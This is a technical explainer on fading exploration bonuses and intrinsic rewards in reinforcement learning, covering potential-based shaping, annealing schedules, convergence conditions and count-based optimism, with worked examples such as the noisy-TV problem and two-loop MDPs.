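# Fading Out Exploration Bonuses and Learned Intrinsic Rewards in Reinforcement Learning

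## What is an intrinsic reward, and why fade it out?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward that defines the task, such as the score in a game, is the extrinsic reward, and people judge the finished agent by it alone. When the extrinsic reward comes too rarely to learn from, designers often add an intrinsic reward during training, which they compute from the agent's own experience or let the system learn. An exploration bonus is an intrinsic reward for trying what is new or uncertain. It can speed up learning a great deal, but it can also change which behaviour earns the most reward and so lead a well-trained agent to do something other than the task. One remedy is to shrink the bonus to zero as training goes on.

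### States, policies and returns

The usual model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, whatever happened earlier. A policy π is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The return is the sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

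G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The value function V^π(s) is the expected return of an agent that starts in state s and follows policy π. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a and then follows π. The goal of reinforcement learning is to find an optimal policy, which has the highest value in every state (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021, *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*).

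*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on a 1999 paper of the same title, gives a small example. A cyclist stands on a row of four positions with a goal beyond the right-hand end. Each move gives a reward of −1, except the move into the goal, which gives 100. With γ = 1, riding straight to the goal from the leftmost position returns −1 − 1 − 1 + 100 = 97. Each detour, one move back and one forward again, lowers the return by 2, so the optimal policy is to ride right from every position.

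### Why add a bonus at all?

The cyclist receives a reward at every move, but many tasks give no reward until the end. A learning algorithm adjusts the policy in response to rewards, so it has nothing to learn from until the agent reaches the goal by chance. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, measured the effect in a nine-room maze in the game Doom. The agent started 270 steps from the goal by the best route and earned +1 only on arrival. A3C, a standard algorithm, scored 0% on its own and 100% with an exploration bonus. From a start 350 steps away, the agent mastered the maze in 66% of runs with the bonus and in none without it.

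Much of the later research uses Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with 24 rooms on its first level and very few rewards. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that an agent pressing buttons at random picks up the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million.

A novelty bonus fills the gap. It pays the agent for reaching states it has rarely seen, so learning can begin at once, and each newly familiar state becomes a base for reaching the next. The agent then trains on the shaped reward,

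r = r_ext + β · r_int,

where r_ext is the extrinsic reward, r_int the intrinsic reward and β the bonus weight.

### Three ways to compute the bonus

The simplest method counts visits. If the agent has taken action a in state s a total of N times, the bonus is 1/√N, so the hundredth visit pays a tenth of what the first one did. The square root has a statistical reason: the uncertainty of an estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Counting breaks down when states are screen images, since almost no image occurs twice. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, therefore derived a pseudo-count from a density model, which assigns a probability to every image. They record the probability ρ of the current image, train the model on that image once more, and record the new probability ρ′. The pseudo-count is

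N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ).

The formula gives about one earlier visit if the probability rises from 0.010 to 0.020, and about ten if it rises only to 0.011. An agent with a bonus proportional to 1/√N̂ (with a small constant added to N̂ to prevent division by zero) learned to move through 15 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge.

The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) of Pathak and colleagues rewards the agent for prediction error. One neural network predicts which action the agent took between two consecutive screens. Training on this task produces a compact description φ(s) of each screen and gives the network no incentive to encode anything the agent's actions do not influence. A second network, the forward model, takes φ(s) and the action and predicts φ(s′), the description of the next screen. The bonus is the forward model's squared prediction error, (η/2)‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖², where φ̂(s′) is the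 prediction and η is a scaling factor. With white noise covering 40% of the agent's view, the ICM agent still learned the Doom maze, while a version that predicted raw pixels did much worse.

Random network distillation (RND), the method of Burda and colleagues, changes what the network has to predict. A target network with fixed random weights turns each observation x into a list of numbers f(x). A predictor network trains on the agent's observations to reproduce those numbers, and the bonus is its squared error ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖². The error is small on familiar observations because the predictor has trained on similar ones. Burda and colleagues name four causes of prediction error: too few similar examples, randomness in the thing predicted, a model too limited to represent the answer, and training that fails to find the best fit. Only the lack of examples indicates novelty. RND removes randomness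 and limited models as causes because its target is a fixed function of the current observation that the predictor can represent.

### When the bonus changes the best policy

Suppose a designer wants the cyclist to learn faster and adds 3 to the reward for every move to the right. Each move to the right then earns +2 and each move to the left still costs 1, so riding back and forth gains 1 point per lap. With γ = 1, doing this forever earns more than reaching the goal. Klassen quotes a real case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

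Exploration bonuses cause the same problem, and the best-known example is the noisy television. An agent explores a maze that contains a screen showing random static, and its bonus is the prediction error of a forward model. The model can't learn to predict the static, so the agent keeps receiving a bonus at the screen however long it trains. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the problem to Schmidhuber's 1991 work, which first used raw prediction error as the reward and soon switched to rewarding the decrease in error over time.

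Even a very small lasting bonus can make watching television more rewarding than reaching the goal. If γ = 0.99 and a goal worth 1 lies 270 steps away in a maze that has otherwise become familiar, the goal is worth 0.99²⁶⁹, or about 0.067, at the start. A bonus of b per step forever is worth b/(1 − γ) = 100b, so watching television has the higher return once b exceeds roughly 0.0007.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards, Pathak and colleagues, 2018) tested the television problem in a nine-room maze with a single reward at the end. The researchers put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents reached the goal consistently after long training. ICM's descriptions did not prevent this, because the agent's own action now caused the random picture. The effect was milder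 than in the thought experiment, where the agent never leaves the screen, and the researchers had designed the environment to produce it.

The same problem arose by accident in Montezuma's Revenge. The emulator sometimes repeats the previous button press at random, so an agent at the edge of a room cannot predict whether its next step will take it out. Burda and colleagues trained an agent with a bonus for forward-model errors, and it settled into moving back and forth between two rooms. Its mean final score was 400, compared with 2,497 for PPO, a standard algorithm, without a bonus.

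RND does not have this weakness, and its mean score of 8,152 on the same game beat the human average of 4,753. But its bonus also changed the agent's behaviour. Once the agent had collected all the extrinsic reward it could reliably get, it often stayed near hazards, jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers called this "dancing with skulls". They tentatively suggest that dangerous positions still earned a bonus because they are hard to stay in and so were rare in the agent's experience. They observed this behaviour by watching the agent play and did not estimate how many points it lost as a result.

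A bonus's effect on an agent's final behavior is easier to measure in tasks that the agent can also learn unaided. In *Minding Motivation*, Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) trained agents on small grid worlds with and without three kinds of bonus, then compared how often the finished agents visited each square, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 2 (no overlap). The agents with plain bonuses scored between 0.27 and 0.99. Some of that difference may be ordinary variation between training runs, since they were compared only with the unaided agent. In a task with a locked door, agents with a count bonus learned faster than unaided agents, which failed in two runs out of ten. In a four-room maze, all three bonuses lowered the average reward.

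### Extra rewards that never change the optimum

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of extra reward that is safe in every MDP. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, and pay

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for a move from s to s′. Every optimal policy for the reward R + F is then optimal for R alone, and the reverse also holds. This is potential-based shaping.

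The reason is that the extra rewards cancel. Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, … their discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels, as does every later term. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, provided that γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, or that the task ends in a state of potential zero. The agent cannot influence where it starts, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and their ranking doesn't change. Shaping also lowers the value of every action in state s by Φ(s), so the best action in each state stays the same.

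In the cyclist example, the four positions can have potentials −9, −6, −3 and 0, and the goal 0. A move right earns an extra 3, as before, but a move left now loses 3. The cyclist collects 9 extra points on any route from the leftmost position to the goal, however often they double back, and riding in circles earns no extra points.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse: an added reward that is not potential-based may make a suboptimal policy look best, unless one assumes more about the MDP. Ordinary novelty bonuses are not potential-based. With γ = 1, potential differences around a closed loop add up to zero, whereas a count bonus is positive at every step of the loop. The theorem also compares two MDPs, and an MDP's reward depends only on the current transition. A novelty bonus depends on the agent's whole history, since the same step earns 1 on the first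 visit and 0.1 on the hundredth. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) points out that task reward plus bonus is therefore not, in general, a valid MDP reward function, although a designer can rebuild many bonuses in potential-based form by letting the potential depend on the history.

### Letting the bonus fade

The other remedy keeps the form of the bonus but shrinks it over time. The cyclist example shows why this can work. If each move right earns an extra β, a lap back and forth earns β − 2. At β = 3, riding back and forth beats reaching the goal, but once β drops below 2, riding straight to the goal is optimal again. The threshold differs from task to task, and in the television example it is less than a thousandth of the goal's reward, so designers usually aim to reduce the bonus to zero. The original optimal policy then becomes optimal again in the limit of training,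 though not necessarily before.

Bonuses fade in two ways. One is annealing, in which a schedule sets the bonus weight at each point of training, for instance by lowering it linearly to zero. Yuan (2022), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, describes a bonus that divides the prediction error by a constant times the elapsed time, which has a similar effect. Annealing works on the noisy television because the weight falls whether or not the static ever becomes predictable. However, the schedule does not depend on what the agent has found. If the weight reaches zero before the agent first meets the extrinsic reward, the agent again has no reward to learn from, which is the problem the bonus was meant to solve.

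Experience-driven fading needs no schedule, because a count bonus shrinks as visits accumulate and an RND bonus shrinks as the predictor improves. The bonus shrinks separately in each part of the environment, so a room the agent has never entered keeps its full bonus however late the agent arrives. The speed of fading depends on the details of training. Burda and colleagues ran up to 1,024 copies of a game in parallel and had to limit how much of the data the predictor trained on, to keep the bonus from fading at a different rate in each experiment. They also divided the bonus by a running estimate of the spread of intrinsic returns, to keep its scale steady across games and over time. The more this estimate falls as the bonus shrinks, the more the division counteracts the fading.

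A bonus that relies on experience to fade will persist where more experience doesn't improve the predictions. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* describes the limiting case, in which transitions are random and even a perfect forward model leaves an expected bonus equal to the entropy of the transition, a measure of its randomness. That bonus never shrinks. The bonus from the skulls persists for a different reason. The RND predictor could eventually learn those screens, but the agent visited them so rarely that a useful amount of bonus remained late in training, in experiments that mostly ran to about two billion frames.

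Researchers also disagree about whether the bonus should vanish. Yuan lists vanishing among the defects of count-based and prediction-error methods, because it leaves the agent with no further incentive to explore, and favours bonuses that renew in every episode. This objection is strongest when the bonus runs out before the agent has found a good solution. Once a good solution has been found, a bonus that keeps renewing continues to pull the agent away from the task.

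## In what sense does a fading bonus preserve the optimal policy?

The claim that annealing preserves the optimal policy can mean two things. The first is about the objective: as the bonus weight β falls to zero, the policies that maximize the shaped reward become the policies that maximize the extrinsic reward. This is true by definition at β = 0, so the useful question is how large the mismatch can be while β is still positive. The second is about the learner: an agent that spent most of its training on the shaped reward ends up with a policy that is optimal for the task. Whether this holds depends on how the agent explores and updates its estimates, and many agents used in practice do not meet the conditions.

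### How much extrinsic return can a bonus cost?

Suppose the bonus is stationary, so it depends only on the current state and action, and always lies between 0 and b. Let V^π be the extrinsic value of a policy π from some state, and let I^π be the discounted sum of the bonuses it collects. The shaped value is V^π + βI^π. A policy that collected the full bonus at every step would get b + γb + γ²b + … = b/(1 − γ), so I^π lies between 0 and b/(1 − γ) for every policy.

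Let π* be a policy with the highest extrinsic value and π_β one with the highest shaped value. Because π_β maximizes the shaped value,

V^{π_β} + βI^{π_β} ≥ V^{π*} + βI^{π*}.

Rearranging gives

V^{π*} − V^{π_β} ≤ β(I^{π_β} − I^{π*}) ≤ βb/(1 − γ).

The left-hand side is the extrinsic return that the agent gives up by optimizing the shaped reward. It can't exceed βb/(1 − γ), so it goes to zero at least as fast as β. With the noisy television, the smallest bonus that kept the agent from the goal reduced its extrinsic return by 0.067, close to the bound of 0.07.

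Pham, Vaze and Chin (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Regularization*, prove a bound of the same form for their own bonus, which favours actions more common in the agent's best past episodes than in its recent play. The bonus ranges from −2βm to 2βm, where m is the average size of the reward in the current batch of experience, and the loss is at most 4βm/(1 − γ). The numerator is the width of the bonus's range, as βb is for a bonus between 0 and b. Only the width matters, because the loss depends on the difference between the bonuses that two policies collect.

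In a problem with finitely many states and actions, the loss reaches zero while β is still positive. Such a problem has a finite number of deterministic policies, and at least one of them is optimal for the shaped reward. Let Δ be the difference in extrinsic return, from the start state, between the best policies and the next best. A deterministic policy therefore loses either nothing or at least Δ. If βb/(1 − γ) is smaller than Δ, the optimum of the shaped reward can't lose as much as Δ, so it loses nothing. The threshold is

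β < Δ(1 − γ)/b.

This condition is sufficient, but the true threshold may be higher because the bound assumes that the second-best policy collects the full bonus at every step and the best policy collects none.

The threshold can also be extremely low. In the television maze, with γ = 0.99 and b = 1, a route to the goal one step longer than the best one has a return only 0.0007 lower, and the bound rules out that route only when β is below about 0.000007. Designers seldom know Δ, so they usually can't tell when a schedule has passed the threshold. If γ = 1, the bound is infinite and gives no threshold. The cyclist example had a threshold of 2 only because every move lost the agent a point.

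### An example with two loops

Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 chooses at the start between two loops and then stays in the one it chose. Loop A gives an extrinsic reward of 1 per step, so its value is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Loop B gives an extrinsic reward of 0.8 per step, for a value of 8, but it also gives a bonus of 1 per step, weighted by β, so its shaped value is 8 + 10β. This exceeds loop A's value when β > 0.2.

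| β | Shaped value of A | Shaped value of B | Extrinsic return lost | Bound βb/(1 − γ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 | 18 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 13 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The gap Δ between the two loops is 2, so the formula gives a threshold of 2 × 0.1/1 = 0.2, which is exact in this example. As β decreases, the bound on the loss falls smoothly, but the actual loss stays at 2 until β reaches 0.2 and then drops to zero. Lowering β from 1 to 0.3 therefore doesn't increase the agent's extrinsic return.

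A linear schedule that starts at 1 and ends at 0 reaches 0.2 after 80% of training. With a budget of a million steps, the wrong loop therefore earns more shaped reward for the first 800,000 steps, and the agent has 200,000 left to learn that loop A is better. A schedule that halves the weight after every tenth of the budget reaches 0.2 after about 23% of training and ends near 0.001, but the bonus then spends much less time at a weight that could help the agent explore.

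These figures are calculated as if the current weight were permanent, which is how most agents treat it. An agent that knew the schedule would switch slightly sooner, since it would expect the bonus to keep shrinking. Under a linear schedule over T steps, the shaped value of loop B is 8 + 10β − 90/T, where β is the current weight. With a budget of 1,000 steps, the crossing moves from step 800 to step 791. With a million steps, the change is negligible.

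### What the learner needs

None of this shows that an agent will switch to loop A when the shaped reward starts to favour it. For small problems, *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) gives conditions under which an agent's behaviour converges to an optimal policy. It studies SARSA, which keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) of each action's value in each state. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and taking the next action a′ in state s′, SARSA moves Q(s, a) a fraction α, the step size, of the way towards r + γQ(s′, a′).

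The agent's choice of actions must meet two conditions that Singh and colleagues call GLIE, for "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration". In every state it visits infinitely often, the agent must try each action infinitely often, and in the limit it must take the action with the highest estimated value. The step sizes must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number, as they do when the nth update has step size 1/n. The infinite sum makes the influence of any early estimate eventually shrink to nothing, and the finite sum of squares lets noise in the rewards average out. The theorem also assumes a finite problem in which the agent can get from any state to any other, rewards with finite variance, and a separate table entry for each action value.

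An example from the same paper shows why exploration has to fade to zero. With γ = 0.9 and no exploration, the better of two actions in one state is worth 75.8 and the other 74.9. If the agent explores half the time, it becomes likely to make a serious mistake further along the better route, and the ranking reverses, with the first action worth 58.6 and the second 58.8. SARSA learns the value of what the agent actually does, so an agent that never stops exploring can settle on a different policy. Q-learning updates towards the best available next action instead of the one the agent takes, so it still learns the correct values in this case, but its behaviour becomes optimal only if it too stops exploring in the limit.

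Singh and colleagues do not discuss bonuses, but a lemma in their proof also covers fading bonuses. Under the lemma, the value estimates converge if the expected target of each update differs from the true value by at most κ times the current largest error plus a term c, where κ is less than 1 and c goes to zero. In their proof, c comes from the agent's occasional non-greedy actions. A bonus that is never larger than b and is weighted by β adds at most βb to c. If β goes to zero, c still does too, and the table converges to the values of the original task. The lemma does not require β to fade at any minimum rate, so any schedule that takes β to zero gives the same limit.

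A fading bonus that preserves the optimal policy in the limit can still leave the agent choosing the wrong loop long after the bonus reaches zero. Suppose the agent with the two loops may now switch at any step. Loop B still has the higher shaped reward exactly when 0.8 + β is above 1. The agent knows that loop A gives a reward of 1 per step, and it estimates loop B's reward by averaging everything it has received there (a 1/n step size). It stays in loop B while β falls linearly from 1 to 0 over T steps. At the end of the schedule, the average bonus it has received is 0.5, so it estimates that loop B gives 1.3 per step. This average drops below 0.2 only after 2.5T steps in total, so the agent keeps choosing loop B for another 1.5T steps after the bonus has gone.

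A constant step size of 0.01 would fix this example, since the estimate would lag about 100 steps behind the true reward. But the squares of a constant step size add up to infinity, so with noisy rewards the estimates would keep fluctuating.

Exploration raises a similar problem, because a bonus stops driving exploration once it has faded. Singh and colleagues prove that an agent is GLIE if, on its nth visit to a state, it acts at random with probability c/n, where c is between 0 and 1, and acts greedily otherwise. These probabilities add up to infinity, but very slowly. With c = 0.5, the expected number of random choices in the first million visits to a state is about seven. An agent that had settled on the wrong action by then would eventually try the others often enough to correct itself, but few training runs would last long enough for this to happen.

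### Belief reward shaping

One method builds the fading into the reward estimate and comes with a proof that the learner recovers. In 2018 Marom and Rosman, in *Belief Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, placed a component called the critic between the environment and the agent. For each transition, the designer gives the critic a prior belief about what the reward might be. The critic updates this belief by Bayes' rule each time the transition occurs and passes the agent the average reward under the hypothesis that is now most probable. When the true reward is a constant μ and the designer's initial guess is μ₀, the agent receives, after n observations,

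λ/(λ + n) · μ₀ + n/(λ + n) · μ.

The guess counts as λ observations. This has the same effect as adding a bonus of (μ₀ − μ) · λ/(λ + n), which fades as the number of real observations n grows. If a designer guesses μ₀ = 1.8 for a step in loop B, where the true reward is μ = 0.8, and sets λ = 10, the agent starts with a bonus of 1 per step, which falls to 0.2 after 40 steps in the loop.

Marom and Rosman prove that Q-learning with this reward still finds an optimal policy of the original task, under three main assumptions. Q-learning's usual conditions must hold, including the step-size conditions above. The rewards seen on each transition must be independent draws from a single fixed distribution. The critic's set of hypotheses must include that distribution, and not on the set's boundary. The proof uses the fact that the step sizes still add up to infinity after any finite early stretch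 of training is discarded. After a long enough stretch, the critic's reward is arbitrarily close to the true one. The lemma about a vanishing error term is one way to prove convergence from there.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the truth is among the hypotheses, and Marom and Rosman point out that the guarantee then fails too. The critic's belief moves towards whichever hypothesis is closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Suppose the critic's only hypotheses for the average of loop B are 1.2 and 1.8. However much data it gets, it will settle on 1.2, so the bonus will fade to a wrong value instead of to zero, and the agent will prefer loop B forever.

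In large problems, the critic can use one belief for a group of transitions, so that experience with any of them reduces the prior's influence on all of them. Marom and Rosman's guarantee then also requires every transition in the group to have the same reward distribution. They note that when rewards are constant, multiplying an ordinary shaping reward by a decaying factor could have much the same effect, but that their method is more general because it also covers rewards that vary at random.

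### When the bonus depends on history

The bound also holds for count bonuses and prediction errors, which depend on what the agent did earlier, even though its derivation assumed a stationary bonus. It requires only that the discounted sum of the bonuses lie between 0 and b/(1 − γ), which is true even if the policy depends on the past.

The argument for a threshold needs repair because it assumed there were only finitely many policies to compare. A policy that remembers the past can delay a single bad move for as long as it likes, which makes the loss arbitrarily small. We can fix the argument by comparing single moves instead. Let δ be the smallest positive amount by which any wrong action lowers the value of a state, V*(s) − Q*(s, a), where V* and Q* are the optimal values. Each wrong move loses at least δ, and all the bonuses still to come can add at most βb/(1 − γ). So once β is below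 δ(1 − γ)/b, the bonuses can't make up for a wrong move, whatever the history.

Most agents don't plan over their own history, however. They act as if the present bonuses would last, so the relevant b is the largest current bonus for any action in any state. Under a count bonus, a single untried action keeps the bound from shrinking. The guarantee therefore requires the agent to keep trying every action, which is also the first half of GLIE.

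Lidayan and colleagues consider history-dependent bonuses of the potential-based form γφ(h′) − φ(h), where h is everything the agent has experienced in training so far and h′ is the same record one step later. They prove that if the potential φ is bounded and never falls during training, then for any ε > 0 there is a point in training after which every policy that maximizes the shaped return has an extrinsic return within ε of the best possible.

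The proof adds up the bonuses over one episode of N steps. As in ordinary potential-based shaping, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving −φ at the start of the episode and γ^N φ at the end. The starting term is the same for every policy. The final term depends on the policy, since some policies discover more than others, but φ is bounded and never falls, so it can rise by ε or more in an episode only a limited number of times. After the last such rise, the bonus adds less than ε to the return of the agent's chosen policy. If that policy still has the highest shaped return, no other policy can beat it by ε or more in extrinsic return.

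One experiment tested such a bonus on 100 levers, with γ = 0.9. One lever gives a reward of 10 and the rest give nothing, and φ is the number of different levers the agent has pulled. When φ = k, the bonus is 0.9 − 0.1k for pulling a new lever and −0.1k for pulling an old one, so the bonus for a new lever is always 0.9 higher while any remain. An agent with this bonus tried more levers than one without it and still learned to pull the correct lever every time. When the bonus instead rewarded variety in the last ten pulls, the agent kept leaving the correct lever to pull others.

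The proof assumes that all episodes have the same length. In the lever example, once the agent has pulled all 100 levers, every further pull earns −10. This makes no difference if episodes always last equally long, but an agent that could end an episode early would have a reason to do so. To prevent this, Lidayan and colleagues add all the remaining bonus terms at the final step of a short episode. In a second experiment, a car had to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, losing a point per step until it reached the goal. A plain bonus for distance from the valley floor taught the agent to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus. When φ was instead the greatest distance reached so far, smoothed over time, the agent learned to reach the goal sooner than it did without a bonus.

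The theorem does not cover many common bonuses. Prediction error and the entropy of the agent's policy both rise and fall during training, so neither can serve directly as a potential that never falls. Lidayan and colleagues suggest splitting a curiosity bonus into an ordinary potential, given by the error of a fixed model, and a second potential, given by the learned model's best accuracy so far on a fixed set of transitions.

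The theorem doesn't give a time by which the bonus becomes harmless, and it assumes that the learner finds the policy with the highest shaped return. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a survey, sorts such guarantees by strength. It classifies belief reward shaping as exact recovery in the limit and this theorem as a weaker, approximate result. The difference matters less in a finite problem, where any deterministic policy that loses less than Δ is optimal, so choosing ε below Δ turns approximate optimality into exact optimality.

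### Decay does not undo earlier updates

Pham and colleagues address the distinction between objective and learner in the proposition that contains their bound. Optimistic Policy Regularization adds its bonus to the rewards that PPO trains on. For each action, the bonus is proportional to 2(p − q)/(p + q), where p is how often the action occurs in the agent's ten best stored episodes and q is how often it occurs in recent play. An action that makes up 30% of the good episodes and 10% of recent play scores 1. The multiplier on this score decreases linearly to zero.

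Proposition 4.10 has three parts. Once the schedule ends, the change to the reward is exactly zero. With constant shaping, the loss is at most 4βm/(1 − γ). Decay does not undo the agent's earlier updates or produce the agent that would have resulted from training without the bonus. Those updates also affect more than the step on which the agent earned the bonus, because PPO passes credit for a reward back to earlier actions, with a weight that shrinks by a factor of γλ per step, where λ is a setting of the algorithm. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, a bonus of 1 adds a total of about 17 to the credit of the actions leading up to it.

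The two loops show how such an agent can get stuck. PPO learns only from the actions its current policy takes. Suppose that after 800,000 steps in loop B, the policy chooses loop A with a probability of one in a million per step. In the remaining 200,000 steps, it will try loop A an average of 0.2 times. The shaped reward now ranks loop A first, but the agent will probably never learn this, because it no longer meets the first GLIE requirement.

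The third part of the proposition describes what decay fails to do, but it does not imply that the surviving updates are harmful. A temporary bonus is useful only if something the agent learned from it survives, such as the way to a distant key. Experiments are needed to determine how much deep-learning agents retain in practice and whether it helps them.

### Fading a potential-based bonus

Potential-based shaping needs no fading to keep the optimal policy, but a designer may still want to phase it out, for instance because the potential is only a rough guide. The obvious way is to multiply the term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) by a weight w that falls over time. This breaks the guarantee. If w_t is the weight at step t, the discounted sum of the bonuses along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, … becomes

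−w₀Φ(s₀) + γ(w₀ − w₁)Φ(s₁) + γ²(w₁ − w₂)Φ(s₂) + …

If the weight is constant, every term after the first is zero. Each time the weight drops, the agent gets a small extra reward for being in a state of high potential.

The remedy is to treat wΦ as a single potential that changes over time, and to use the new weight for the state the agent enters and the old weight for the state it leaves:

F = γw′Φ(s′) − wΦ(s).

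Each state's potential is now added once and subtracted once at the same weight, so only −w₀Φ(s₀) remains. Bahrpeyma credits the general theorem to Devlin and Kudenko (2012). The theorem requires potentials to stay bounded in a task that never ends. In a task that ends, the final potential must not depend on the agent's last action, and it is usually set to zero.

In the cyclist example, suppose the weight on the potentials, which rise from −9 at the first position to 0 at the fourth, drops from 1 to 0 in the middle of the ride. Without the pairing, a cyclist already at the fourth position has collected 9 points, while one still at the first has collected none and will get none later, so the total bonus depends on where the cyclist is when the weight drops. With the pairing, the cyclist at the first position receives 0 − (−9) = 9 points on the next move, and both end with 9.

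The size of the error depends on how suddenly the weight falls. If a linear schedule lasts T steps, the weight drops by 1/T per step, and the leftover reward is at most Φ_max/(T(1 − γ)), where Φ_max is the largest absolute value of the potential. With Φ_max = 100, γ = 0.99 and a million steps, this bound is 0.01. If the weight halves in one step, the leftover can be as large as 50. Changing the weight only between episodes avoids the error, provided the potential is zero at the end of each episode. The leftover also vanishes as the weight settles at zero, so the unpaired version still has the weaker, asymptotic guarantee of any other fading bonus.

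Correct pairing preserves the objective, but as Bahrpeyma points out, the theorem concerns the decision problem and not any particular learning algorithm. With the paired bonus, the correct table entry for an action is its original value minus wΦ(s), so all the entries change as w falls. Suppose a state has potential 10 and two equally good actions, one last updated when w was 0.8 and the other when w was 0.3. Their entries differ by 5, and the action that the agent tried less recently looks worse. The difference disappears only if the agent tries both again.

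When an agent learns from a replay buffer, a store of past transitions, the terms no longer cancel if it recomputes the potential of the state it entered with the current weight but keeps the old value for the state it left. Recomputing both with the current weight gives a valid potential-based bonus at that moment. The learning problem then changes slightly over time while its optimal policies stay the same, but the theorem does not guarantee that a neural network will track the changing values.

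## How fast may a bonus based on experience shrink?

A count bonus needs no schedule, but the designer still has to choose a formula, which sets how fast the bonus fades. If the bonus shrinks too slowly, the agent spends much of its training on actions it could already have ruled out, but if it shrinks too quickly, a few unlucky results can make the agent abandon the best action permanently. For problems small enough to keep a table of visits, researchers have found that the bonus should not shrink faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of visits.

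### Why the bonus has to cover the error

Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 with an unknown probability and 0 otherwise, and the agent estimates the action's value by averaging the rewards so far. If the estimate is too high, the agent keeps taking the action and corrects the estimate with new data, but if it is too low, the agent stops taking the action and the error remains. A bonus guards against this by raising each estimate by as much as it is likely to be too low. Researchers call this principle optimism in the face of uncertainty.

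If every raised estimate is at least as high as the true value, the agent's mistakes are temporary. The agent picks the action with the highest raised estimate, and that estimate is at least as high as the best action's true value. So either the chosen action is about as good as the best one, or its bonus is still large and will shrink when the agent takes the action.

Hoeffding's inequality shows how large the bonus must be. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the probability that the average of n independent payoffs falls short of the true mean by ε or more is at most exp(−2nε²). With a bonus of ε = β/√n, this bound is exp(−2β²), which doesn't depend on n, so the agent has the same protection after ten visits as after ten million. With a bonus of β/n, the bound is exp(−2β²/n), which rises towards 1 as n grows, so the inequality soon gives almost no protection.

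### A better arm abandoned for ever

The risk is easy to see with two slot-machine arms. The safe arm always pays 0.5, and the agent knows this, so it gets no bonus. The risky arm pays 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, which makes it better by 0.1 per pull on average. The agent tries the risky arm and stays with it as long as its average payoff plus its bonus is at least 0.5. If it starts with a run of zeros, the average is 0 and only the bonus counts:

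| Zeros in a row | Bonus 0.9/n | Bonus 0.9/√n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.45 |

With a bonus of 0.9/n, the agent leaves the risky arm after two zeros in a row, which have probability 0.4² = 0.16. It never comes back, because the arm's count stops changing and so its bonus stays at 0.45. With a bonus of 0.9/√n, the agent leaves only after four zeros in a row, which have probability 0.4⁴, or about 0.026.

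The agent can also leave after a better start. With a bonus of 0.9/n, it leaves whenever the zeros outnumber the ones by two, and the probability that this ever happens is (0.4/0.6)², or 44%. With a bonus of 0.9/√n, the zeros must outnumber the ones by more than 1.8√n, and the probability of that is about 5%.

Raising the bonus to 5/n fixes this example, since zeros must then outnumber ones by 11 before the agent abandons the risky arm, which happens about 1% of the time. But if the risky arm pays with probability 0.51 instead of 0.6, the agent abandons it 64% of the time. With a bonus of 5/√n, the probability of abandoning the better arm at any given count is at most e⁻⁵⁰, however close the two arms are.

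### MBIE-EB: near-optimal for the true problem

Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, extended the idea to problems with many states. Their algorithm, MBIE-EB (model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus), records the average reward R̂(s, a) of each action and the observed frequency T̂(s′ | s, a) of each next state. It then solves

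Q̃(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ Σ T̂(s′ | s, a) max Q̃(s′, a′) + β/√n(s, a),

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over actions a′, and takes the action with the highest Q̃. Because the bonus is inside the equation, it also raises the value of states that lead to little-explored places.

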